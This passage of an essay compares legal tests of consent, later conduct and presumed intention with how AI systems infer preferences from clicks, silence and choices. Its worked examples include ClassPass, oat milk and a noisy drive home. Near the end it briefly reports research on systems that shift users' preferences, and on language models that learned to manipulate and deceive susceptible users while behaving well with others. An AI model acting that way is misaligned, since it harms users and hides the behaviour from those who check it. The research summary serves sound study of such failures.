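In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla bought a $39 trial month with ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. After that, the price was $79 a month. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms, then started again about a year later, and she sued. ClassPass replied that its terms of use required her to take disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit had to decide whether she had agreed to those terms.

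American courts routinely enforce a website's terms when users tick a box to say that they agree, but rarely when the website claims that users accept the terms just by browsing. ClassPass did something in between by linking to its terms near the buttons. In such cases, the company must show that the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and that the user did something that unambiguously showed agreement.

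Chabolla had passed through three screens, each with a notice in small gray print. On the first, the notice stated that clicking "Continue" meant agreeing to the terms, but it was below a Facebook button that she had no reason to use. On the second, it read "By signing up you agree", but the only button was labeled "Continue", and nothing indicated that clicking it would sign her up. On the third, "I agree to the Terms of Use" came just before a button labeled "Redeem now", near a question about gift cards. Judge Mendoza's majority opinion held that no screen met both requirements and that the three faulty notices could not be combined into a proper one.

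Judge Bybee dissented. Chabolla had seen three notices, clicked three times and entered her card number, and he thought that together these were overwhelming evidence that she had agreed. Bybee is right that several weak signals can add up to a strong one, but this works best when the signals are independent. These were not, because someone who ignores the gray print on the first screen will probably ignore it on the next two.

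The law here is unsettled. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *Godun v. JustAnswer* in April 2025, and one of the judges wrote separately to urge the court to reconsider its approach. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (Goldman, 2026) describes a later dispute over a different ClassPass sign-up screen. The court found that Chabolla's case was different, partly because this user had created an account through Facebook and the screen had a clearer heading. Probably neither woman read the terms. The legal test is whether a reasonable user would have noticed them and known what the click meant, so even a valid click on "I agree" reveals very little about what the person wants.

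### Boxes that are already ticked

European Union law is stricter about permission to use personal data. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and to be given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's preamble states that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent.

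In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice applied this standard to an online lottery. The entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to place tracking cookies on users' devices. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, partly because nobody could tell objectively whether users had agreed. They might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box.

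Some invented numbers show why this makes sense. Suppose the box is already ticked and half of all visitors are willing to accept the cookies. If all the willing visitors leave the tick in place, and 90 percent of the unwilling ones do too because they never notice the box, the tick raises the probability that a visitor is willing only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose the box starts empty, and 20 percent of willing visitors tick it, along with 1 percent of unwilling ones by mistake. A tick now means a 95 percent chance that the visitor is willing.

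The stricter rule, however, excludes some people who would have been willing. With these numbers, they make up about 45 percent of those who leave the box empty. The law allows this error to prevent the worse one of using the data of people who never agreed. A system that learns preferences shouldn't treat the empty box as a refusal, just as it shouldn't treat an unrated song as one the listener dislikes.

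### What does a click show?

We can ask similar questions about a rating, a click or an hour of viewing, though the judges in these cases were not discussing recommenders. Did the person notice that there was a choice, understand what they were choosing and have a real alternative?

A click on a video shows that someone noticed it, but not that they noticed the other videos on the page. Suppose a user has no preference among ten videos, one of which is always at the top. On half of her visits she clicks the top one without looking further, and on the rest she looks at all ten and picks at random. She will choose the top video 55 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent. If a system uses the exponential behavior model with β = 1 and assumes that she always considered all ten, it will estimate that the top video is worth ln 11, or about 2.4 units, more to her than any other, even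 though she clicks it more often only because of its position.

People also click before they have seen the video, so a misleading title can get a click from someone who hates what follows. Viewing time avoids that problem, but if the next video starts by itself while someone is cooking, her failure to stop it is like the lottery player's failure to untick the box. A rating is more deliberate, and people usually know that it expresses an opinion, but they may not know how the company will use it. Five stars for a taxi driver may mean only that nothing went wrong. When a chatbot developer asks someone to choose the better of two bad answers and gives no way to reject both, the choice shows only which one the person thinks is less bad.

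Some signals that fail a legal test of consent can still help a system infer preferences. Courts ask whether people knew what their conduct would convey because the answer can bind them to a contract. A system that is only estimating what someone likes may learn more from behavior she doesn't think anyone is interpreting, since she has no reason to adjust it for an audience. The European rule addresses a separate question, whether the company may collect data about that behavior.

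### Engagement compared with what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well engagement matches what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. The site ranked posts by predicting what each user would do, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post for two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person both sets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

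People rated posts from the engagement ranking only slightly higher overall than posts from the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political posts lower (by 0.18). Posts chosen by the ranking also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. If time spent were a reliable sign of approval, we would expect a much clearer preference for the posts the ranking chose.

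The researchers then ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it removed posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so people may still want flattery even after deliberating about what they want. The test was also limited to those twenty or so posts per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

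A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares X's ranking with people's broader values. It surveyed 715 American users about their values in the fall of 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

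Epstein and colleagues think replies may be part of the reason. The posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to argue, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts like it, and argue with those too.

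The study did not test this explanation by experiment, and its evidence on replies is thin. The researchers had 961 labeled acts of engagement from 149 people. If the 6.8 percent share they give for replies applies to these, only about 65 were replies. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests a remedy that the Saskatchewan judges would recognize, which is to interpret a person's reply in light of their earlier ones. A system with a record of those earlier replies could then distinguish a reply from someone who usually congratulates friends from a reply by someone who usually argues.

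## What does later conduct show about what people agreed earlier?

Earlier behavior can explain a later act, as Achter's short replies about other grain explained his thumbs-up. Courts also treat what people did after making a contract as evidence of what they had agreed. Suppose a bakery must deliver bread to a café "in the morning", and the café accepts bread at 11:30 every day for a year. This suggests that "morning" meant any time before noon. But perhaps the café's owner wanted the bread by breakfast and was too easygoing to complain.

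### What people did before they quarreled

Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and other commercial deals. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) gives that state's version of section 1-303, which defines three kinds of evidence about what an agreement means:

- Course of performance is how the parties have acted while carrying out the contract in dispute. It counts only if the contract calls for repeated performance, and if the other side knew what was happening, could have objected and went along with it.
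- Course of dealing is how the same parties behaved under earlier contracts.
- Usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or a line of business that people there can expect others to follow it.

A court must first try to read all of this as consistent with the contract's words. If it can't reasonably do so, the words take priority, then course of performance, then course of dealing, then usage of trade. So if the café's contract said "by 9 a.m.", a year of deliveries at 11:30 would not change what those words mean, though it might show that the café had given up its right to complain.

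The drafters trusted performance because the parties know best what they meant, and their action under the agreement "is the best indication of what that meaning was", according to a comment reprinted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. In *Cole v. Industrial Fibre Co* (1931), a dispute over commissions on canceled orders, Chief Justice Stacy of North Carolina relied on how the parties had read their contract during its "peaceful life". Before a dispute, neither side is trying to win a lawsuit, and performing a contract usually costs money. A company that pays a monthly charge for years probably thinks it owes the charge. In a decision published by Justia, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a contract to supply the army with beef in Cuba. The supplier relied on a reading that had appeared only "after the event". The court preferred the reading that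 "the men on the spot" had adopted at the time, which the supplier seemed to have accepted.

### Two price increases in Hawaii

*Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981) shows how far an American court may go in using later conduct to interpret a contract. Nanakuli, a paving contractor on Oahu, bought all its asphalt from Shell under a long-term contract made in 1969, which set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". When Shell raised its price in 1970 and again in 1971, it let Nanakuli pay the old price for another three or four months to finish jobs Nanakuli had already bid on. In January 1974 Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton and refused to delay the increase for Nanakuli. Nanakuli sued, arguing that such delays, which it called "price protection", were part of the contract.

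Shell replied that it had merely done its customer two favors. A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Ninth Circuit restored it. The two occasions were the only earlier price increases under the contract, and Judge Hoffman held that the jury could reasonably treat them as showing how Shell understood the deal. He also thought price protection was consistent with the written price, because it made an exception to that price without abolishing it.

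The two occasions alone are weak evidence. Suppose Shell would certainly have held the price if it thought the contract required this, and otherwise would have held it as a favor four times out of five. Two occasions then favor Nanakuli's reading by only about 1.6 to 1. The evidence about the local market was much stronger. Government agencies on Oahu did not let pavers pass on price increases, so suppliers there routinely protected them on work already bid. Shell's local representative visited Nanakuli's offices at least weekly, and Nanakuli had painted its trucks "Shell white".

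### The English refusal

In *Whitworth Street Estates v Miller* (1970), the House of Lords had to decide whether English or Scottish law governed a contract for building work in Scotland. Lord Reid refused to use anything the parties had said or done after making the contract to interpret it. Otherwise, he said, a contract could mean one thing on the day it was signed and something different a month or a year later.

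The Lords applied the same rule in *Schuler v Wickman* (1973). Wickman had the sole right to sell a German company's presses in Britain, and the contract made it a "condition" that Wickman's representatives visit six named firms every week. That came to about 1,500 visits, and Wickman missed some. The Lords would not use the parties' later behavior to work out what "condition" meant. A majority held that the German company could not end the contract over a single missed visit, largely because that result would be so unreasonable. Courts across the Commonwealth took a similar approach. McLauchlan (1999) argued in *A Contract Contradiction* that this approach is inconsistent with how courts decide whether a contract exists at all.

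Lord Reid's argument is weaker than it first appears, because later conduct can be evidence of an earlier meaning without changing it, just as a fingerprint found in March can help show who was in a house in January. But practice sometimes drifts. If the bakery delivered at 8 for the first month and had slipped to 11:30 by the sixth, the recent deliveries are weak evidence of the original deal.

Another objection is that people can stage their conduct. A company that expects a dispute may start acting as if its own reading of the contract were settled, hoping the other side won't notice. American law limits this by requiring that the other side knew about the conduct and had a chance to object. It also helps to ask whose interests the conduct served.

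McLauchlan gives a good example in *Edwards v O'Connor*, which New Zealand's Court of Appeal decided in 1991. A woman sold her fishing business and later denied that the sale included her fishing quota, the right to a share of the catch. After the signing, her lawyer had written to demand the rest of the price *for the quota*. She had also told someone outside the deal that the quota went with the boat, and complained about how little the buyers were paying for it. She had nothing to gain by staging any of this. The court ruled for the buyers, but it followed the old approach, asking what a reasonable person would infer, and did not mention her admissions in its judgment.

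In 2021, New Zealand's Supreme Court allowed courts to consider evidence of later conduct, in the same decision that approved private dictionaries. The judges added that such evidence will not often be relevant and that courts must weigh it carefully. Conduct that fits one reading of a contract may also come from generosity or a mistake about the contract, so McLauchlan expects it mostly to confirm other evidence. He notes that without evidence of the earlier negotiations, the seller in the fishing case could have argued more easily that she had misread her own contract. The New Zealand rule seems better than the English ban, since judges can discount later conduct when it is weak evidence and still use it when it is strong.

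### Why grain traders don't want leniency to count

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein makes a different objection, that people often deliberately behave more generously than they agreed to. Bernstein's 1996 article *Merchant law in a merchant court* examines how the National Grain and Feed Association settles disputes between its members. The association began arbitrating in 1896 and has published written opinions since 1902. Members must bring these disputes to its arbitrators, and the association may suspend or expel a member who refuses. Its detailed trade rules apply unless a contract changes them. Traders usually make a deal by telephone and then exchange written confirmations.

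Bernstein found that the arbitrators rely on custom and conduct less than courts do, even though they come from the trade and know its customs far better than a judge does. They do not let a course of performance, a course of dealing or an unwritten custom override a written contract or the trade rules, and they turn to unwritten custom only when neither covers the issue.

Bernstein's explanation is that traders follow two sets of norms. Relationship-preserving norms govern how they treat each other while they hope to keep doing business, and end-game norms are those they want a third party to apply once the relationship has broken down. Courts that follow the Code use conduct from the working relationship to decide disputes that arise after it has broken down. They assume that people's actions show what their contract means, but the traders may have deliberately written one thing and done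 another.

Bernstein (2007), in *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work*, gives the example of a buyer who keeps some grain in stock and usually forgives a short delay. Sellers know this, so they don't take expensive precautions against being late, and they may offer him a better price. He still wants the right to insist on the deadline if a seller becomes careless or starts serving him last because he is accommodating. A contract that excused only sellers who had taken proper care would require proving to an outsider what proper care was and whether the seller took it, which would cost too much. It is cheaper to write a strict deadline into the contract and let the buyer decide when to relax it.

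If a court treats a buyer's leniency about late deliveries as a new contract term, the buyer loses the choice of when to enforce the deadline. A buyer who knows this has a reason to protest every late delivery, even the harmless ones, so the rule discourages the flexibility it was supposed to reflect.

Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, reports that cotton merchants, like grain merchants, have almost entirely left the public courts for private rules and arbitration. The grain system is still running, and under its October 2025 rules each case goes to three arbitrators with experience of the issues (NGFA, 2025).

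But membership in these systems is imperfect evidence that traders dislike the Code's approach, since members also get cheaper decisions from people who understand the business. The grain association's rules already contain many of the trade's customs, so its arbitrators lose less by ignoring unwritten ones. Drahozal's *Commercial norms, commercial codes, and international commercial arbitration* tests the argument in a setting closer to the courts, with arbitrators who are less likely to be specialists in the goods. The International Chamber of Commerce tells its arbitrators to take account of trade usages in every case, and other leading institutions have similar rules, but these rules don't tell arbitrators to do the same with the parties' own past dealings. Drahozal therefore disagrees with Bernstein about trade usage, but his evidence offers little support for relying on past dealings.

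### Waiver and the clauses that guard against it

A person waives a right by giving it up or choosing not to insist on it. Waiver lets courts respect leniency without rewriting the contract. If "morning" always meant before noon, the bakery was never late, and the café cannot start demanding earlier bread. If the bakery was late and the café waived its right to complain, the café cannot sue over last month's deliveries, but it can usually demand punctual bread after giving reasonable notice. It may lose that power if the bakery has relied on the leniency, for example by selling its second van. If the two agreed to a later time, they modified the contract, and the café needs the bakery's consent to change it back.

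When conduct could show either what a contract means or that a party waived one of its terms, the Code's drafters say in their comments that they prefer waiver where this is needed to keep contracts flexible and prevent surprise. That answers part of Bernstein's objection, because the forgiving grain buyer can restore his deadline by sending a message. But he still has to remember to send it, and a jury may decide, as Nanakuli's did, that the contract required what he considered a favor.

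Many contracts therefore contain a no-waiver clause, under which overlooking one breach does not excuse the next. Another common clause allows changes only in a signed document. American courts often hold that a party can waive even these clauses by ignoring them for long enough. The UK Supreme Court was stricter in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), where a tenant behind on its payments for office space relied on an oral agreement to reschedule them. The court held that the oral agreement had no effect because the contract required changes to be in writing and signed.

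### Six cartons of the wrong milk

Bernstein was writing about grain, but an assistant that learns from what its user doesn't object to can make the same mistake as the courts. Suppose a user tells her assistant to order unsweetened oat milk every week. It orders the sweetened kind by mistake, and for six weeks she says nothing. She may approve, because she never cared much about the sugar, or she may be patient and not think the mistake worth a message. She may also not have noticed, or she may have minded at first and then come to like the sweetened milk.

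Suppose these explanations seemed equally likely at the start, and that she has a one in five chance of complaining in any week when she minds. Suppose also that if her taste changed, it changed after three weeks.

| Explanation | Chance of six silent weeks | Probability after six silent weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 100% | 36% |
| Patience | 26% | 9% |
| Inattention | 100% | 36% |
| Changed taste | 51% | 18% |

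More silence will make patience less likely, but it can't distinguish approval from inattention, because she would be silent in either case. Suppose that in the seventh week she buys a carton of unsweetened milk herself. If the chance of this is 60 percent for a patient user and 5 percent under each of the other explanations, the probability of patience rises from 9 to 56 percent, so this one purchase, which took money and effort, is more informative than six weeks of silence.

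The legal categories suggest a different response to each explanation. If she approves, the assistant has learned that "unsweetened" was a loose description. If she was patient, she has waived her complaint about six cartons but still wants the next one to be right. If she didn't notice, there is no course of performance, because the Code requires knowledge. If her taste changed, the assistant should update her order but keep a record of her earlier preference to help it interpret her older choices.

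The assistant can find out which is true by telling her about the mistake and asking what she wants. Until she answers, it should go back to unsweetened milk, since her instruction is equivalent to an express term. It should also be slow to extend her tolerance to anything more serious, because accepting the wrong milk doesn't mean she has agreed to a loose reading of her prescriptions.

A designer could also borrow the no-waiver clause by adding a setting that stops the assistant from treating uncorrected mistakes as approval. Without that setting, a user who understands how the system learns, like Bernstein's grain buyer, has to object to every small error to keep it from becoming permanent.

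### People who are still finding out what they like

The drafters of the Code assumed that the parties knew what they meant when they signed. Someone who has just joined a film service may not yet know which films she enjoys. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically. A learner chooses repeatedly and finds out how good each choice was. A predictor sees only the choices and tries to infer the learner's reward function, which stays fixed while she learns it.

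What the predictor can recover depends on how she learns. One possibility is that she is a "no-regret" learner. In the simplest case, where the situation is the same each time, her regret after *T* choices is

$$\text{Regret}(T)=T\max_a R(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(a_t)$$

where *R*(*a*) is the true value of option *a* and *a*ₜ is her choice at time *t*. This is how much she has lost by not picking the best option every time. She is a no-regret learner if her average regret per choice shrinks toward zero.

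The predictor can then identify good options simply by assuming that her last choice is her favorite. If values lie between 0 and 1, acting on that guess loses at most one unit more in total than the bound on her own regret. But the predictor can't reliably learn how much she likes everything else. Someone who watches only thrillers behaves the same way whether she dislikes all other films or enjoys every genre equally.

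The predictor can learn more if she follows the exponential behavior model and her estimates of the options approach their true values quickly enough. It can then estimate the difference in value between two options by taking the logarithm of the ratio of how often she chose each, and dividing by β. Suppose β is 1 and that, once she knows her own taste, she picks thrillers 70 percent of the time, comedies 20 percent and documentaries 10 percent. Thrillers are then worth ln 3.5, or about 1.25 units, more to her than comedies. If she spends her first 30 evenings sampling the genres equally and follows those percentages exactly afterward, the predictor's estimate of this difference is only 0.90 after 100 evenings, but 1.22 after 1,000.

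In this case later conduct is the better evidence, because the early choices were experiments. The results are mathematical proofs that were not tested on real people, and the method requires the predictor to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that the exponential model does not capture the limits of human reasoning. And because the true reward function never changes in the model, a predictor built this way would treat a real change of taste as slow learning.

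### When the system changes the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) treats a person's preferences, represented by a reward function, as part of the situation an AI system acts in. The system's actions can therefore change those preferences. A system that doesn't account for this influence may earn a higher score by making people easier to please, even if nobody intended it to.

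The designer then has to decide which preferences count. Suppose the assistant keeps sending sweetened milk until the user prefers it. If her taste at the end is the standard, the assistant has served her well, and a system built to meet that standard has an incentive to change her taste. Using her original taste instead would count this as a failure, but it would also stop the assistant from ever adapting to a change that she welcomes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Each one either allowed influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious to be much use.

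Later experiments suggest that the danger arises in practice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the models still learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

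Lord Reid's worry about drifting meanings is much more persuasive here than for building contracts, because the system that interprets the conduct can also cause it. The Code's test needs strengthening for the same reason. The user may know what the assistant is doing and be free to object, yet accept the sweetened milk only because six months of drinking it has changed what she likes. Her original instruction, and choices she makes where the assistant has no influence, are better evidence of whether she would have wanted that change.

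## May a court presume that people intend what their acts naturally cause?

English and American criminal courts now let a jury infer that people intended the natural consequences of their acts, but a judge may not order the jury to do so. A murder jury may have only a single act to interpret, rather than the years of conduct often available in a contract case, and the defendant has every reason to deny what he meant by it. Judges used to deal with this lack of evidence by presuming that people intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do.

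The presumption is a reasonable rule of thumb, since a person who throws a brick at a window usually expects the glass to break. But some courts applied it so strictly that almost no evidence of what the person was actually thinking could rebut it. Designers of preference-learning systems can make a similar mistake when they assume that people know what their choices will cause.

### Ten seconds in Woolwich

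On March 2, 1960, Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich, London, with stolen scaffolding clips in his car. Leslie Meehan, a policeman who knew him, told him to pull over. According to the House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960), Smith accelerated instead, and Meehan clung to the car as it zigzagged up the road. After about 130 yards, Meehan fell under an oncoming car and died of his injuries.

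The prosecution argued that Smith intended to cause Meehan serious injury, which is enough for murder in English law. Nobody suggested that Smith meant to kill him. Smith testified that he had panicked and hadn't realized that Meehan was still holding on. The judge told the jurors that they could find that Smith intended serious harm if a reasonable man would have realized it was likely. They convicted Smith of murder, and the judge sentenced him to death. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the conviction to manslaughter, because the jury should have asked whether Smith himself, in "the relevant ten seconds", understood how likely serious injury was.

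The Lords restored the murder conviction. Viscount Kilmuir held that once the jury was satisfied that Smith was deliberately doing something unlawful to Meehan, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated". The test was what an "ordinary, responsible man" would have foreseen. Kilmuir thought the presumption was just another way of applying this test. Smith could have rebutted the presumption only by proving insanity, diminished responsibility or an inability to form any intention.

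Kilmuir relied partly on *R v Philpot* (1912), in which a man had strangled his wife. The foreman told the judge that the jurors were "unanimously and emphatically" of the opinion that Philpot had not realized the consequences of his actions. The judge replied that the law held him to intend those consequences and asked the jurors to reconsider. They then convicted him on the basis of the presumption, despite what they had believed about his mind.

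The appeal court in Smith's case had preferred a milder version. Under this version, it is usually reasonable to infer that people foresee and intend the natural consequences of their acts, but a jury should not draw that inference if the rest of the evidence shows it to be wrong. The court took this wording from a 1950 judgment by Lord Denning about a husband accused of driving his wife away. Denning was one of the five Lords who heard Smith's case, and he agreed with Kilmuir without giving reasons of his own.

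Reliance helps to justify an objective test in contract law, but there was no such reliance in Smith's case. The jury had to decide how much he was to blame.

Parliament reversed the ruling seven years later, in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Hansard (1967), the official record of its debates, shows that the House of Commons approved the change after two very short speeches. Under section 8, a court or jury does not have to infer that a person intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of the person's acts. It must decide from all the evidence whether the person did intend or foresee it. Jurors may still conclude that a man who drives as Smith did knows what will happen, and many probably would.

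### What "presume" can mean

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the same presumption in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom, who was 18, admitted killing a woman named Annie Jessen. The charge required proof that he did so "purposely or knowingly". His lawyer denied this, and two mental health experts described his state of mind. On the lawyer's account, Sandstrom had a personality disorder that alcohol had made worse. The judge told the jurors that the law "presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". They could have understood this in several ways:

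- A conclusive presumption requires jurors to find intention once they find a voluntary act and its ordinary consequence. Nothing the defendant proves about his own mind can change that.
- A rebuttable presumption requires the same finding unless the defendant answers it. If it shifts the burden of persuasion, he must prove that he lacked the intention. If it shifts only the burden of production, he need only offer some evidence that he lacked it.
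- A permissive inference leaves jurors free to find intention from the act or to decline to.

Suppose that, after hearing the experts, the jurors thought it 60 percent likely that Sandstrom had acted purposely or knowingly. Under a conclusive presumption, they must find that he did, regardless of that estimate. They must also find that he did if he has to prove the opposite by a preponderance of the evidence, because they think the opposite only 40 percent likely. If he only has to produce some evidence, the experts' testimony is enough, and the state must then prove his intent beyond a reasonable doubt. The state has the same burden under a permissive inference, and 60 percent does not meet it in either case.

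The Supreme Court unanimously held the instruction unconstitutional. Reasonable jurors could have taken the presumption as conclusive, or as requiring Sandstrom to prove he lacked intent, and either reading relieved the state of its duty to prove every element of the crime. Montana's highest court had said "some" contrary evidence would have been enough to rebut the presumption, but the jurors weren't told this. They had heard that the state must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, but they might have thought the presumption met that burden.

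Justice Rehnquist joined the decision but doubted that these jurors had noticed the lawyers' distinction between "infer" and "presume". He may well have been right, but the jury gave no reasons for its verdict, so nobody could rule out that the instruction had determined it.

### Foreseen results and wanted results

Section 8 required English juries to decide what the defendant actually intended or foresaw, but it did not settle how much foresight amounts to intention. The House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) describes the confusion that followed. In *Hyam*, a 1970s case, a woman had burned down her romantic rival's house, killing the rival's children. Three of the five Lords upheld her murder conviction, each using a different test. One required her to have foreseen that death or serious injury was highly probable, another that it was probable, and the third that there was a serious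 risk of it.

In *Moloney*, the case of the soldier who shot his stepfather, Lord Bridge narrowed the test to something close to certainty. But he also suggested asking juries, using the old phrase, whether the defendant had foreseen death or serious injury as a "natural consequence". These questions were soon put to a jury trying two striking miners, who had pushed a concrete block off a bridge to stop a taxi taking another miner to work and killed the driver. The jury convicted them of murder. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and the Lords agreed that the questions were misleading because they did not mention probability.

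Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge first told the jury to ask whether Woollin had realized that serious injury was virtually certain, but later spoke of a "substantial risk" instead. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because "substantial risk" blurred the distinction between intention and recklessness. Lord Steyn approved the stricter test, under which a result that the defendant foresaw as virtually certain counts as intended. He accepted that, under this test, some terrorists might not be guilty of murder, such as one whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team.

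Lawyers still argue about whether such foresight *is* intention or only strong evidence of it. *Woollin*, a commentary on the case of the same name, reads *Moloney* as treating foresight only as evidence, except when the person sees the result as inevitable. The man who boards the plane to Manchester illustrates this exception.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) drew a different line thirteen days before *Sandstrom*. Massachusetts law ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above almost everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners in 1971, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. The law overwhelmingly favored men, and a lower court thought its consequences for women "too inevitable to have been 'unintended.'"

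The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Legislators could certainly foresee the effect on women, but discriminatory purpose requires that they chose the law at least partly "because of" the harm to women, and not merely "in spite of" it.

Under the *Woollin* test, the legislators would have intended the harm, because it was virtually certain and they could foresee it. The two courts asked about intention for different reasons, in *Woollin* to classify a killing and in *Feeney* to decide whether a legislature meant to disadvantage women. Preference inference is closer to *Feeney*. If a person acts because of an effect, their reward function gives it a positive value. If they act in spite of it, as a dental patient does with drilling, the value is negative but something else outweighs it. If they are indifferent, the value is zero. An assistant that treated every foreseen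 effect as wanted would wrongly infer a positive value in the last two cases.

### The noisy drive home

The exponential behavior model, in which people choose better options more often, contains a milder form of the presumption, because its usual version assumes that people know their options and what each will lead to. It improves on the judges' rule by comparing options, so it infers nothing about what a person wants from an effect that would have followed whatever they did. But the designer still assumes that the person has foresight, much as Kilmuir did when he asked what an ordinary man would have contemplated.

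Suppose a woman drives home late at night along a lane, and her engine wakes a man who lives there. Her navigation assistant considers two hypotheses, that she wanted to wake him and that she didn't care. If the lane is the only way home, she would take it under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was when only one plane was leaving London.

Now suppose there is also a quicker road that passes no houses. Someone who wanted to wake the man would take the lane with probability 0.9, and someone who didn't care would take it with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, then once she takes the lane there is a 90 percent chance that she wanted to wake him.

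But the quicker road may have opened only last month, and she may not know about it. Someone who didn't care about the man and didn't know about the new road would certainly take the lane. The table starts with all three hypotheses equally likely. Its last two columns show what happens if the assistant then tells her about the road.

| Hypothesis | Chance of taking the lane | Probability after one trip | If told, and she keeps to the lane | If told, and she switches |
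|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to wake him | 90% | 45% | 88% | 8% |
| Didn't care | 10% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Overlooked the road | 100% | 50% | 11% | 83% |

Adding the third hypothesis halves the probability of malice, but the result is still too high because few people drive out of their way to wake strangers. If the prior probabilities are 1 percent for malice, 79 percent for indifference and 20 percent for oversight, one trip along the lane raises the probability of malice to only about 3 percent.

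Watching more trips without telling her anything would help little, because she would keep taking the lane if she had overlooked the road and would nearly always take it if she wanted to wake him. An assistant that could represent only travel time and noise would do worse, because it could explain the longer route only by concluding that she likes the noise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a system leaves out something that affects behavior, the reward function it learns may absorb the person's beliefs and constraints.

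The same reasoning explains part of the disagreement in *Feeney*. The lower court pointed out that Massachusetts could have helped veterans with a milder preference. The federal government and about 41 states added points to veterans' scores, usually five or ten. If extra points had helped veterans as much as an absolute preference, choosing the harsher law would have been good evidence of hostility to women. But extra points help veterans less, so legislators who cared only about veterans also had a reason to choose the harsher law.

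### Can behavior alone separate wants from errors?

The driver's three hypotheses came from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could learn if it had to work out both what people want and how well they pursue it. They call the link between the two a planner. It takes a reward function *R* and produces a policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* explain the observed behavior if

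$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any reward function at all, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply output what the person does. So even a complete record of what the driver would do in every situation puts no limit on what she might want. Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate explanations, which fit the behavior perfectly and are useless:

- She wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and she acts as she does regardless.
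- She is perfectly rational, and whatever she does is what she wants. The reward is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other.
- She is perfectly irrational and always does what she wants least. The reward is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other.

A sensible explanation also has an equally good opposite. Reverse the reward function, and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel out:

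$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A driver who wants to get home quickly and sometimes takes a wrong turn behaves exactly like one who wants to get home late and usually takes the quick route by mistake.

The natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that it doesn't help:

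1. Any pair that explains the behavior contains enough information to reproduce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behavior itself.
2. The degenerate pairs add only a few lines of code to a description of the behavior, so they are among the simplest possible.
3. Reversing a sensible pair also takes only a few lines, so it and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. A sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must also describe the person's biases. For example, it must specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

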